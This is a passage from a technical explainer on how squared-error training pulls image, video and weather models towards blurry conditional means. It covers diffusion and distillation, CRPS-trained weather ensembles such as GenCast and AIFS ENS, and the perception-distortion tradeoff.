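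Taking fewer steps brings the average back. In the pixel example, if the program jumps straight to zero noise instead of lowering the noise gradually, the output is the network's estimate at that point. In the first run, a jump from noise level 4 gives 0.19, slightly lighter than mid-grey. A jump from level 2 gives 0.38, and one from level 0.5 gives 0.998, which is almost white. The second run starts closer to the dividing line and takes longer to settle, so a jump from level 0.5 still gives only 0.58. Real models start with far more noise, and a single step from there gives almost exactly the conditional mean.

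In a whole picture, the broad shapes have already settled at a moderate noise level, so a jump from there preserves them but averages over the fine texture, which is still unsettled. The result looks like the output of an ordinary squared-error network that was given more information about the layout. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* restricts its feature loss to low noise levels because of this blur.

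Some steps matter less than others. *PartDiff* (2023) skips the noisiest steps by starting from a noisy version of the low-resolution picture instead of pure noise. For 500 test images per collection, raters saw its output beside SR3's, along with the low-resolution input, and chose the better output. If the shortcut didn't reduce quality, they would choose each method half the time. PartDiff could reach almost the same quality as SR3 with fewer steps. But for a given number of steps, raters chose it less often when the enlargement factor was larger. Greater enlargement leaves more of the broad structure undecided, so the low-resolution picture is a poorer substitute for the steps that would have formed that structure.

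### Distillation

Distillation avoids much of this blur by giving a fast network different training targets. A slow diffusion model, the teacher, turns many samples of random noise into finished pictures. A second network, the student, then learns to produce each picture from its noise sample in one step. If the teacher adds no fresh noise along the way, each sample leads to exactly one picture. The student then doesn't have to average over several possible pictures, so squared error can be a suitable loss.

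In the pixel example, the teacher maps every positive starting value to white and every negative one to black. A student trained on these pairs learns to do the same. If the training had paired the same starting values with randomly chosen true pixels, half of the positive values would have been paired with black and half with white, and the student would have learned to output grey. The two trainings use the same loss and the same true pixels, and differ only in the pairing.

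A related design is the consistency model, which Gutha and colleagues describe as learning the direct mapping from noise to image. It should produce the same finished image from any point on the path between the two.

The student's function is still hard to learn, because the correct output jumps from black to white at zero and networks tend to learn smooth functions. Suppose the student's output instead rises gradually from black to white as the start goes from −0.5 to 0.5. If the starts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about a tenth of them fall in this range and produce grey. A photograph contains many undecided details, so some of them will be near a dividing line for almost any start.

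This is probably one reason one-step systems rarely rely on distillation alone. SMFSR, for example, needed an adversarial loss to recover fine detail, because a discriminator can learn to reject the intermediate greys.

Zhu and colleagues did not use a random start. They took SDXL, a large text-to-image model, and treated the input photograph as if it were a noisy version of the desired result. The "noise" to be removed is then the difference between a photograph that is sharp throughout and one with a soft background. They fixed the noise-level setting at one intermediate value and retrained a small part of the network to make the change in a single step. They did this for speed and accuracy, since added noise tends to disrupt the structure of the original photograph and errors accumulate over many steps.

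Without random noise, however, the network can give only one output per photograph. A wide lens captures light from slightly around the edges of foreground objects, so the correct result depends on surfaces the original photograph doesn't show. Squared error again favours an average wherever these surfaces are uncertain. The feature, edge and adversarial terms in BokehDiff's loss counteract this averaging. Zhu and colleagues compute all of them on the finished pixels rather than on the compressed code inside the model. These terms are useful here because BokehDiff removes the many-step chain that had made them unnecessary.

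### What restorers and video generators are trained on

*Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (2024) traces how diffusion-based image restorers have moved from training a whole network for one task towards adapting a general image generator. SR3 and similar systems were trained from scratch and took the low-resolution picture as input alongside the noise. Later ones, such as ResShift, start denoising from the low-resolution picture instead of pure noise. StableSR, DiffBIR and SUPIR keep an existing generator's weights fixed and train only a small added network that steers it towards the input, often using a text description as well. Wu, Dong and Wei (2026) still build on this kind of generator in *TUDSR*. They found that results at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels are often extremely poor, and attribute this to enlargement factors and picture sizes beyond those the models were made for.

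In diffusion image generators, squared error usually applies to a compressed code rather than to pixels. The generator learns to remove noise from the code, and a decoder, often trained with feature and adversarial losses, turns the clean code into an image. The image's sharpness therefore depends on both the denoising steps, which produce one plausible code, and the decoder, which adds texture that the code leaves out.

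Real photographs are harder to upscale, because nobody knows exactly how blur, noise and compression have damaged them. Sahak, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Robust Image Super-Resolution in the Wild*, acknowledged that diffusion models had not yet beaten the best adversarial networks on such pictures. Their model, SR3+, beat them by training on artificial combinations of many kinds of damage. They also added noise to the low-resolution input during training, so that the network would depend less on the input's exact details. Ho and Saharia had used a similar method when they chained several SR3 models together, because each model had trained on clean small pictures but then received the previous model's imperfect output.

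Many video generators, including Meta's Movie Gen and Tencent's HunyuanVideo (both 2024), use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, on compressed codes of whole clips. Training mixes a clean code $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$ in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$, and the network predicts the difference $\varepsilon - x$ from the mixture. The loss is again squared error, so the network learns the average difference. At $t = 1$ the mixture is pure noise, and the best prediction is $\varepsilon$ minus the conditional mean of $x$. Subtracting this from the noise in one full step leaves exactly the conditional mean, the blurry average of all the clips that fit the prompt. Many small steps lead instead to one of those clips. The video predictors of Mathieu and colleagues had to generate each frame in one pass.

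Some restoration methods need no training for their task. They use a general diffusion model of images and, at each step, push the picture towards agreement with the damaged input. The size of this push usually can't be computed exactly, so most of these methods approximate it. In principle they draw samples from the conditional distribution, but Gutha and colleagues point out that researchers seldom check whether the samples have the right proportions, partly because true samples for comparison are scarce. Researchers mostly check whether a single result looks plausible. Gutha and colleagues argue that searching for the most probable image suits this goal better, and they built a method to do so.

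However, the most probable image can be untypical. If each of 1,000 pixels is independently white with probability 0.6 and otherwise black, the most probable image is entirely white, but almost every sample has around 400 black pixels. When pixel values follow a bell curve, the most probable value is the mean, so choosing the most probable image would smooth away the grain just as squared error does.

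## Weather forecasting: a loss that scores a set of forecasts

Weather forecasters need more than one plausible future, because a storm that probably won't arrive may still be worth preparing for. Many forecasters now use neural networks. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to predicting the next frame of a video. GraphCast, a network that Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes two recent maps of the global atmosphere and predicts the map six hours later. Each map contains about 86 million numbers, which give wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at 13 heights and at the surface, on a grid with points about 28 km apart at the equator. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast repeats this step forty times, feeding each predicted map back in as input.

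The same two weather maps can lead to many different futures, because instruments measure only part of the atmosphere and small errors in the starting state grow with every step. GraphCast was trained on squared error, so its forecasts tend towards the conditional mean, which gets smoother as the range of possible futures widens.

### The double penalty

Meteorologists knew one form of this problem, which they call the double penalty, long before they used neural networks. If a forecast shows a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast put it.

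Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of four grid points, each equally likely.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Full-strength storm at one of the points | 1.5 |
| No storm | 1.0 |
| Quarter-strength storm at all four points | 0.75 |

When a storm's location is uncertain, forecasting no storm gets a better squared-error score than guessing where it will hit, and forecasting a faint storm spread over the possible locations scores best. A misplaced storm incurs a double penalty, once where it was forecast and once where it hit. With physics-based models, this mainly made forecasts harder to compare. When squared error is the training loss, the double penalty also weakens the storms in the forecast.

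Subich and colleagues calculate by how much. Take weather patterns of one size, such as waves 400 km long, and scale them so that the true pattern has a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast pattern has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the true one, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. A forecast with a correlation of 0.9 should therefore keep 90 percent of the pattern's strength, and one with a correlation of 0.5 only half. At full strength, a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 has an error of 1, no better than a map without the pattern.

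Small patterns are usually harder to predict than large ones, and the correlation between forecast and truth falls as the forecast reaches further ahead, so fine detail fades first. When Subich and colleagues followed the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, the strength of its 400 km patterns closely tracked their correlation with the truth.

### GraphCast's smooth storms

In five-day forecasts by the full GraphCast model, patterns about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy (the square of their strength). In a forecast made three and a half days ahead, winter storm Eunice of February 2022 was too weak and too smooth.

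*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast with a diffusion model that produces many different forecasts from the same starting point. The comparison used humidity maps of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Each of the diffusion model's forecasts was sharp, both one day and fifteen days ahead. The average of 50 of them was blurry, especially at fifteen days, and GraphCast's single forecast looked much like this average.

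Averaging also distorts quantities computed from the map. If the wind at some point is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, so the wind speed computed from it is also zero. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, while the diffusion model's had almost no such bias.

Smoothing can also make a model look more skilful than it is, because it lowers squared error without adding information. The *GraphCast* paper (2022) therefore includes a comparison that allows for optimal blurring, to check that smoothing alone didn't explain the model's advantage over the physics-based forecast.

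### The continuous ranked probability score

Weather services already had a score for sets of forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares one true value $y$ with a whole forecast distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'| .$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution, and $y$ is the outcome (in some earlier formulas it was the input). The score is the forecasts' average distance from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other, and lower is better.

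For the pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, this gives:

| Forecast | Distance from truth | Half the distance between draws | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always black | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White 90%, black 10% | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Every shade equally likely | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Black or white, half each | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 or 2, half each | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

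Constant grey scores better than random black and white under squared error, but worse under CRPS, because the second term of CRPS improves the score when draws differ from each other. In the last row the draws differ even more, but they are so far from the truth that the score is worse than for grey.

The true distribution always has the lowest expected CRPS, and the reason is again the theorem about averages. An equivalent formula for the score is

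$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\big)^2\, dz ,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[y \le z]$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. At each threshold $z$, this is the squared error of a prediction about a yes-or-no outcome. The best prediction is the average of the zeros and ones, which is the true probability. CRPS thus still leads to an average, but an average of probabilities. A probability of one half describes the pixel correctly, whereas a grey pixel does not.

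### Training on two forecasts

To train on CRPS, one runs the network several times on the same input with different random numbers, then scores the resulting forecasts together at every grid point. Two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough:

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac12\,|x_1-x_2| .$$

Treating the two forecasts as the complete distribution would give the last term a weight of only one quarter, because half of the possible pairs compare a forecast with itself. That weight rewards spread too little, which makes the network overconfident. If a pixel is white with probability 0.6, a network trained this way would learn to make it white 70 percent of the time. With a weight of one half, the loss is called the fair CRPS, and the network learns the correct 60 percent.

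The fair version is flawed because the loss is zero whenever $x_1$ equals the truth, whatever the value of $x_2$. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines 95 percent fair CRPS with 5 percent of the uncorrected version, which keeps a small penalty on an inaccurate second forecast.

### GenCast and the physics-based ensemble

Weather services have long produced sets of forecasts, called ensembles, by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading example. The same method works less well with a network trained on squared error, because its forecasts are all smooth and tend to differ too little from one another.

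In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested the diffusion model GenCast against ECMWF's ensemble. They trained GenCast to remove noise from weather maps and used CRPS only as a test score. The training data covered 1979 to 2018, and they compared sets of 50 forecasts from each system throughout 2019. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and time ahead. These combinations overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 1,320 independent tests. The main results leave out rain because the reference data for it were unreliable.

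To isolate the effect of diffusion, GenCast's developers also trained its architecture to predict the next map directly, and made an ensemble by perturbing the starting states. GenCast had a lower CRPS than this version on 99 percent of the combinations. The direct version's forecasts were blurry, and their spread was too small for their errors.

### ECMWF's networks trained on CRPS

ECMWF's own network, AIFS, was originally trained on squared error. Lang and colleagues built a version that trains directly on CRPS and adds random numbers inside the network's layers. Squared-error training would have suppressed the effect of these numbers, but CRPS training preserves it. The original AIFS's forecasts visibly lost fine detail between the first and tenth day, while the new version's did not.

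Lang and colleagues compared 50 forecasts from the new network with 50 from the physics-based ensemble for February to September 2024. The network's forecasts were 5 to 20 percent better for most variables in the upper air, but often worse in the stratosphere. They attribute the worse results to the low weight their loss gave to those heights.

ECMWF put the network into operation on 1 July 2025 under the name AIFS ENS (ECMWF, 2025). It produces 51 forecasts per run and runs alongside the physics-based system. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25 percent for the upper air and better temperatures near the ground, but the physics-based ensemble remained better for wind speed ten metres above the ground. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to parts of the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems gave early warning of a possible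 extreme event, but both predicted too little rain. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid is about three times as coarse. In deserts, however, AIFS ENS forecasts traces of rain that never falls.

A model trained on CRPS also needs less compute to make a forecast than a diffusion model does, because its network runs only once for each six-hour step. Lang and Magnusson add that CRPS training gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in ECMWF's tests.

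### FGN and later models

Google DeepMind has also moved from diffusion to CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a set of four networks trained separately on the fair CRPS of two forecasts. In a test on 2023 weather, with 56 forecasts from each system, FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5 percent lower than GenCast's. FGN also produced a forecast eight times faster. Its average tropical cyclone track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead, though part of this advantage came from shorter time steps.

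FGN is also much larger than GenCast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss function. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million weights, while GenCast has 57 million in total. Alet and colleagues also tested a smaller, single-network version trained only on one-step forecasts, and it still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

Newer work has focused partly on reducing the computing needed for training. *U-Cast* (2026) describes a network that first learns to make a single forecast using absolute error, then trains more briefly on the CRPS of two forecasts. The switch is smooth because a single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. Each additional network for the ensemble repeats only the second stage, which takes 1.2 days on one graphics processor, about a hundredth of the computing needed for each FGN network.

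Diffusion-like methods remain competitive too. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) use flow matching to turn an ordinary single forecast into a range of realistic weather maps. They report better results than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all the main variables of WeatherBench, a standard set of tests.

### Realistic points, unrealistic maps

CRPS as described so far scores each grid point separately, so a forecast can score well even if its values at different points don't fit together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always the same colour, both black or both white with equal probability. A forecast that draws each pixel independently, with black and white equally likely, has the best possible CRPS of 0.25 at both pixels, but half of its pictures contain one black pixel and one white. Alet and colleagues make the same point about using a separate weather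 model for each location.

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) used sine waves to demonstrate the problem. The truth was a wave of fixed wavelength, shifted by a random distance, and each forecast consisted of eight randomly shifted waves. Changing the wavelength of the forecast waves did not change the pointwise CRPS, because wavelength does not affect how often a randomly shifted wave takes each value at a given point.

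The remedy is to smooth both the forecasts and the true map, then score the smoothed maps and the remaining fine detail separately. In the two-pixel example, the true average of the pixels is always 0 or 1, while independent draws give an average of 0.5 half the time. The expected CRPS of this average is 0.31 for the independent forecast and 0.25 for the correct one, so the loss can now distinguish them. With three levels of detail, the loss also identified the correct length of the sine waves.

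Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel then applied a two-level version to ECMWF's network and compared eight forecasts a day throughout 2019 with those from the pointwise loss. The usual skill scores were nearly identical, but the forecasts from the pointwise loss had too much small-scale variation, such as wobbles in pressure contours that should be smooth. The new loss reduced this excess but did not eliminate it. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, in operation since 12 May 2026, replaces the pointwise loss with a multi-scale one. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, this and other changes reduced artefacts in the forecasts.

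FGN produces fairly realistic maps even with a pointwise loss. To check how well neighbouring points fit together, Alet and colleagues calculated CRPS for averages over whole regions, and FGN's was 8.7 percent lower than GenCast's. They think this is because all the randomness in each step comes from 32 numbers, which affect the whole globe. The network can't vary millions of points independently with so few numbers, so the easiest way to get each point right may be to learn how they vary together. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee realistic maps, and some of FGN's humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh.

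Researchers therefore still check the maps in other ways. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) uses CRPS to compare ensembles, but also measures spatial structure and the strength of patterns at each size separately.

### Sharpening a single forecast

An ensemble isn't the only way to restore fine detail. Subich and colleagues kept GraphCast as a model that makes one forecast and changed its loss function. For patterns of a given size, let $a$ be their strength in the forecast, $b$ their true strength and $c$ the correlation between them. The squared error is then

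$$(a-b)^2 + 2ab\,(1-c) .$$

The first part penalizes the wrong strength and the second a poor match. Because the second part is proportional to $a$, weakening an uncertain pattern lowers the penalty for misplacing it. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$, which removes this advantage. For a true strength of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the two losses are:

| Strength in the forecast | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
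|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Unlike squared error, which is lowest at half strength, the adjusted loss is lowest at full strength. Subich and colleagues continued training the published GraphCast network with the adjusted loss on weather from 2016 to 2021. This took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch.

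In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian in 2022, both the old and new versions of the model placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the old one made it unrealistically weak. Over that summer's tropical cyclones, the new version predicted strength much better than the old one and position equally well.

The finest scale at which the model is realistic reportedly improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. However, the two figures measure different faults, since the first is the scale at which the old model's patterns had become too weak, and the second is the scale at which the new model's patterns become too strong in long forecasts. A forecast with the right amount of detail may also put it in the wrong places, and a single sharp forecast doesn't show how likely that is.

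ECMWF also runs a single-forecast version of its network, called AIFS Single. It went into operation in February 2025 with squared error as its loss, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Clare and colleagues found that the 2026 version's forecasts were somewhat less smooth, but that this didn't directly improve the usual scores.

### When the average is still useful

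The average of a good ensemble is still the best choice for anyone who needs one forecast with the lowest expected squared error. If the ensemble has the correct distribution, the average of $N$ independent forecasts has $1 + 1/N$ times the expected squared error of the true conditional mean, or 1.02 times for an ensemble of 50. Price and colleagues designed GenCast to produce sharp individual forecasts, yet its average was at least as accurate as the physics-based ensemble's average on 96 percent of the combinations tested.

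The average of a set of forecasts is a poor guide to rare events. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing relief supplies for a heatwave costs a twentieth as much as the harm they would prevent, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5 percent. Three forecasts of a heatwave out of 50 would justify it, even if the average of all 50 showed an ordinary summer day.

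## The tradeoff between accuracy and realism

Methods that make sharper pictures usually lose accuracy. On BSD100, SRGAN's PSNR was 2.4 dB lower than that of the squared-error network it started from, although people rated its pictures much higher. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that optimizing a different measure of accuracy can't reliably remove this conflict when an input has more than one possible true image.

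### Distortion and realism

The proof needs separate definitions of the two goals. Distortion is the average difference between the output and the true image,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat{x})],$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure that is zero for identical images and never negative. Squared error and feature distances both qualify.

Realism, which Blau and Michaeli call perceptual quality, is a property of a method's outputs as a group and doesn't depend on how closely each output matches its true image. Let $p$ be the distribution of real images and $q$ the distribution of the method's outputs over all inputs. The realism index $d(p,q)$ is a distance between the two, so a lower value means more realistic outputs. It is zero only when the distributions are the same.

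One such distance is directly related to tests in which people try to spot the fake. Suppose an observer sees a single image, equally likely to be real or generated, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer knows both distributions and chooses the one that gives this image the higher probability. This observer is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)| ,$$

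where TV stands for total variation. For the pixel that is black or white with equal probability, this gives:

| Output | Total variation | Best observer is right | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey | 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Always black | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Black or white at random | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

Realism is easy to achieve on its own. A program could ignore its input and return a random real photograph. The output would be perfectly realistic, but its distortion would be very high.

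### The mean and the most probable value

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with a signal that takes only the values −1, 0 and 1. The input $y$ is the signal plus noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the three values have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 beforehand, the same calculation as for the noisy pixel in a diffusion model gives:

| Observed $y$ | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Mean | Most probable value |
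|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% | 54% | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 9% | 21% | 70% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 89% | 0.87 | 1 |

Minimizing squared error gives the mean, which can be any number between −1 and 1, although the signal is always −1, 0 or 1. Choosing the most probable value avoids impossible outputs, but here it never gives 0, because even at $y = 0$, −1 and 1 are each more probable than 0. The true signal is 0 a fifth of the time, so the outputs again have the wrong distribution.

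They repeated the comparison on pictures made of 100 small tiles, each a handwritten digit or a blank. The collection had 54,000 digit images and 5,400 blanks, so a blank tile was 5,400 times as probable as any particular digit image. After they added noise, the mean gave blurry digits, while the most probable picture contained more blank tiles as the noise increased. Gutha and colleagues favour searching for the most probable image, but with heavy noise that search could therefore end at a blank.

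### The tradeoff theorem

A task may have a distortion measure that happens to work. If the signal in the example were never 0, choosing the more probable of −1 and 1 would give each value half the time, which matches the signal. But this match depends on the exact probabilities. If 1 had a probability of 0.6, the same rule would output 1 about 62 percent of the time.

Blau and Michaeli proved that every measure with a unique best method is fragile in this way. The best output for an input depends on the conditional distribution for that input, not on how often the input occurs, so making some inputs more common doesn't change the best outputs. It does change both $p$ and $q$, and they stay equal under every such change only if the best method draws its output for each input at random from the conditional distribution. But random outputs can minimize the average distortion only if they all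 tie for the lowest value. A method that always picked one of them would then do equally well, so the best method would not be unique.

Different images may have the same features, so several methods can tie for the lowest feature loss. Blau and Michaeli proved that when this happens, at least one of the tied methods produces images with the wrong distribution, so minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee realism.

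Their main theorem describes the best realism attainable at each level of distortion. As the allowed distortion grows, the best realism index never rises, because a looser limit only adds methods to choose from. The curve is also convex, so it bows towards the corner where distortion and realism would both be good. Suppose we take the best methods at two levels of distortion and toss a coin for each input to decide which one to use. The average distortion of this mixture is halfway between the two levels. For total variation and most other common distances, its outputs are at most as far from the real distribution as those of the two methods are on average. The best method at the halfway level must be at least as realistic as this mixture.

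A convex curve that never rises must keep falling until it reaches its lowest value. A method on the curve can therefore become more accurate only by giving up realism, unless it has more distortion than full realism requires. This holds for any distortion measure, though the amount of realism lost may differ. When distortion is already close to its minimum, reducing it slightly further sacrifices a lot of realism. Likewise, a small gain in realism near the other end of the curve adds a lot of distortion.

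Methods far from the curve can still improve in both accuracy and realism. This would explain why PSNR and human ratings rose together across the older methods in the comparison by Ledig and colleagues, and why only SRGAN got higher ratings with a lower PSNR.

The weight on the adversarial loss determines how heavily training penalizes unrealistic images, so changing it moves a network along the curve. Blau and Michaeli trained denoising networks on the digit pictures with different adversarial weights. As the weight increased, the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One network's outputs had the same squared error as the most probable picture but were far more realistic.

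### At most three decibels

Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, full realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible mean squared error, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR.

A method that draws one sample from the conditional distribution shows why. Its outputs are fully realistic because, across all inputs, they have the same distribution as the true images. But their variance for a given input adds to the lowest possible squared error. A sample varies around the conditional mean exactly as much as the true image does, so the expected error is twice that minimum, as with the black-or-white pixel, where it rose from 0.25 to 0.5.

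The limit gives only a rough check on real systems, because benchmarks average PSNR rather than squared error. SMFSR, the one-step network with an adversarial loss, had a PSNR 3.3 dB lower than its most accurate competitor's. The conditional mean would probably score at least as well as that competitor, so SMFSR seems to have lost slightly more accuracy than realism alone required.

The increase in error can be much smaller than 3 dB. Suppose the signal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input adds independent noise of the same size. The best estimate in squared error is half the input, with an error of 0.5. These estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.71, so they are too close to zero overall. Multiplying the input by 0.71 instead of 0.5 restores the correct spread and raises the error to 0.59, an increase of 0.7 dB, whereas sampling would raise it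 to 1.

### The exact curve for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found a formula for the whole curve when squared error measures distortion:

$$D(P) = D^* + \max(P^*-P,\,0)^2 .$$

Here $P$ is the largest allowed Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of the outputs and that of real images, and $D(P)$ is the lowest mean squared error that any method can reach within this limit. $D^*$ is the mean squared error of the conditional mean, and $P^*$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of conditional means and that of real images. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared difference that can be achieved by pairing outputs with real images.

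The formula follows because the squared error of any method is $D^*$ plus the average squared distance between its outputs and the conditional means. The fully realistic method with the lowest error therefore turns the blurry averages into real-looking images while changing them as little as possible.

This can be better than sampling. Suppose a pixel is white (1) with probability 0.9 for half of the inputs and black (0) with probability 0.9 for the other half.

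| Method | Output for the two kinds of input | Expected squared error | Fully realistic as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | No |
| Sample | Random, with the right probabilities | 0.18 | Yes |
| More probable colour | 1 and 0 | 0.10 | Yes |

Always choosing the more probable colour produces equal numbers of white and black pixels, which is the right proportion. It moves each conditional mean by only 0.1, so $P^*$ is 0.1 and the formula gives $D(0) = 0.09 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$. Sampling has nearly twice that error.

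Freirich and colleagues showed that sampling is optimal in special cases, such as when the input determines some features of the image perfectly and contains no information about the rest. The black-or-white pixel is an extreme example, because the input gives no clue to its colour. They consider such cases unlikely in most practical tasks.

But the more accurate method hides the uncertainty, because it always returns white for the first kind of input even though the pixel is black in a tenth of cases. Blau and Michaeli's measure of realism pools the outputs for all inputs, so it doesn't penalize this false certainty. The CRPS, a score used for weather forecasts, does penalize it. The expected score is 0.09 for sampling and 0.10 for always choosing the more probable colour, where lower is better. A forecaster who needs to know how likely a storm is is therefore still better off with samples.

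Freirich and colleagues also proved that one can reach every point between the two ends by averaging two images. If $\hat{x}_0$ is the output of the best fully realistic method and $m$ the conditional mean, the best output for an intermediate $P$ is

$$\hat{x}_P = \left(1-\frac{P}{P^*}\right)\hat{x}_0 + \frac{P}{P^*}\,m .$$

In the pixel example, an equal blend gives outputs of 0.95 and 0.05. This halves the distance from the real distribution and raises the error from 0.09 to 0.0925. Removing the remaining distance adds three times as much error, bringing it to 0.10.

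They tried this with the existing super-resolution networks EDSR, built for low pixel error, and ESRGAN, a successor to SRGAN. A blend of 12 percent EDSR and 88 percent ESRGAN had about the same pixel error as one version of SRGAN but a better realism index. This index compared only the averages and covariances of patches 9 pixels wide, so it could miss many visible faults. Still, blending finished images takes little computation and adjusts the balance without training another network.

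### Sixteen super-resolution methods

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging BSD100 images fourfold, including SRResNet, SRGAN and the network of Johnson and colleagues. They measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score that compares the statistics of a picture's brightness patterns with those of natural photographs. They used six measures of distortion, including pixel error, SSIM and a distance between VGG features.

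No method in any of the six plots combined low distortion with good realism. Among the methods that came closest, better realism went with higher distortion, even for distortion measures meant to agree better with human vision. The most realistic methods had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square pixel error of the most accurate ones, or nearly double the squared error.

The empty corner of the plot is weak evidence of a limit by itself, because methods later than these 16 might enter it. According to Blau and Michaeli, super-resolution methods before 2016 occupied only the accurate but unrealistic part of the plot. The theorem guarantees that no method can reach some region, but it doesn't locate that region's boundary for photographs.

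Blau and Michaeli therefore recommended reporting two scores for every restoration method, one that compares the output with the true image and one based on the output alone. One method is clearly better than another only if it scores better on both. The PIRM super-resolution challenge of 2018 used this approach, and a study of human opinions supported it. The NTIRE challenge of 2026 has separate tracks for PSNR and visual quality, so a team in the PSNR track has no reason to avoid blur.

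### Moving the average onto real images

If the best realistic image is a slightly altered conditional mean, a restoration method could start from that blurry mean instead of from noise. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, PMRF.

PMRF trains two networks. The first learns to restore images with ordinary squared error, so its output $f(y)$ approximates the conditional mean. The second uses flow matching, as many video generators do, to turn these blurry outputs into sharp images. Each training example for the second network mixes a true image $x$ with a starting image $z_0$,

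$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,z_0, \qquad z_0 = f(y) + \text{a little noise},$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network predicts the difference $x - z_0$ from the mixture. To restore a picture, PMRF starts at $z_0$ and takes many small steps in the predicted direction.

The added noise is necessary because many true images can share one conditional mean. In the pixel example, some pixels with a conditional mean of 0.9 are white and others are black, so a rule without randomness can't send the starting value 0.9 to both. A little noise spreads the starting values around 0.9 and 0.1. The paths can't cross, so the upper half of the starting values must end at white and the lower half at black. This mapping is the best fully realistic solution for that example. Too much noise lowers the accuracy of the restored image, and too little makes it less realistic.

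Ohayon and colleagues proved that, without added noise, PMRF is fully realistic and has no more error than sampling. The proof requires each starting image to lead along exactly one path, which isn't always true, as in the pixel example. They also proved that PMRF reaches the best possible error in the bell-curve example, but they didn't prove this for images in general.

The test compared PMRF with ten other systems on 3,000 photographs of faces damaged by blur, shrinking, noise and compression. The table includes five of the ten. DifFace and BFRffusion are diffusion models, while GFPGAN and the two versions of VQFR use adversarial losses. FID compares the averages and covariances of a trained network's features for two groups of images. Lower FID and NIQE scores are better.

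| Method | PSNR (dB) | FID | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMRF | 26.37 | 37.5 | 4.12 |
| BFRffusion | 26.21 | 41.5 | 4.97 |
| GFPGAN | 24.99 | 46.7 | 4.42 |
| DifFace | 24.80 | 38.4 | 4.29 |
| VQFR, version 1 | 24.07 | 41.8 | 3.69 |
| VQFR, version 2 | 23.23 | 46.8 | 4.17 |

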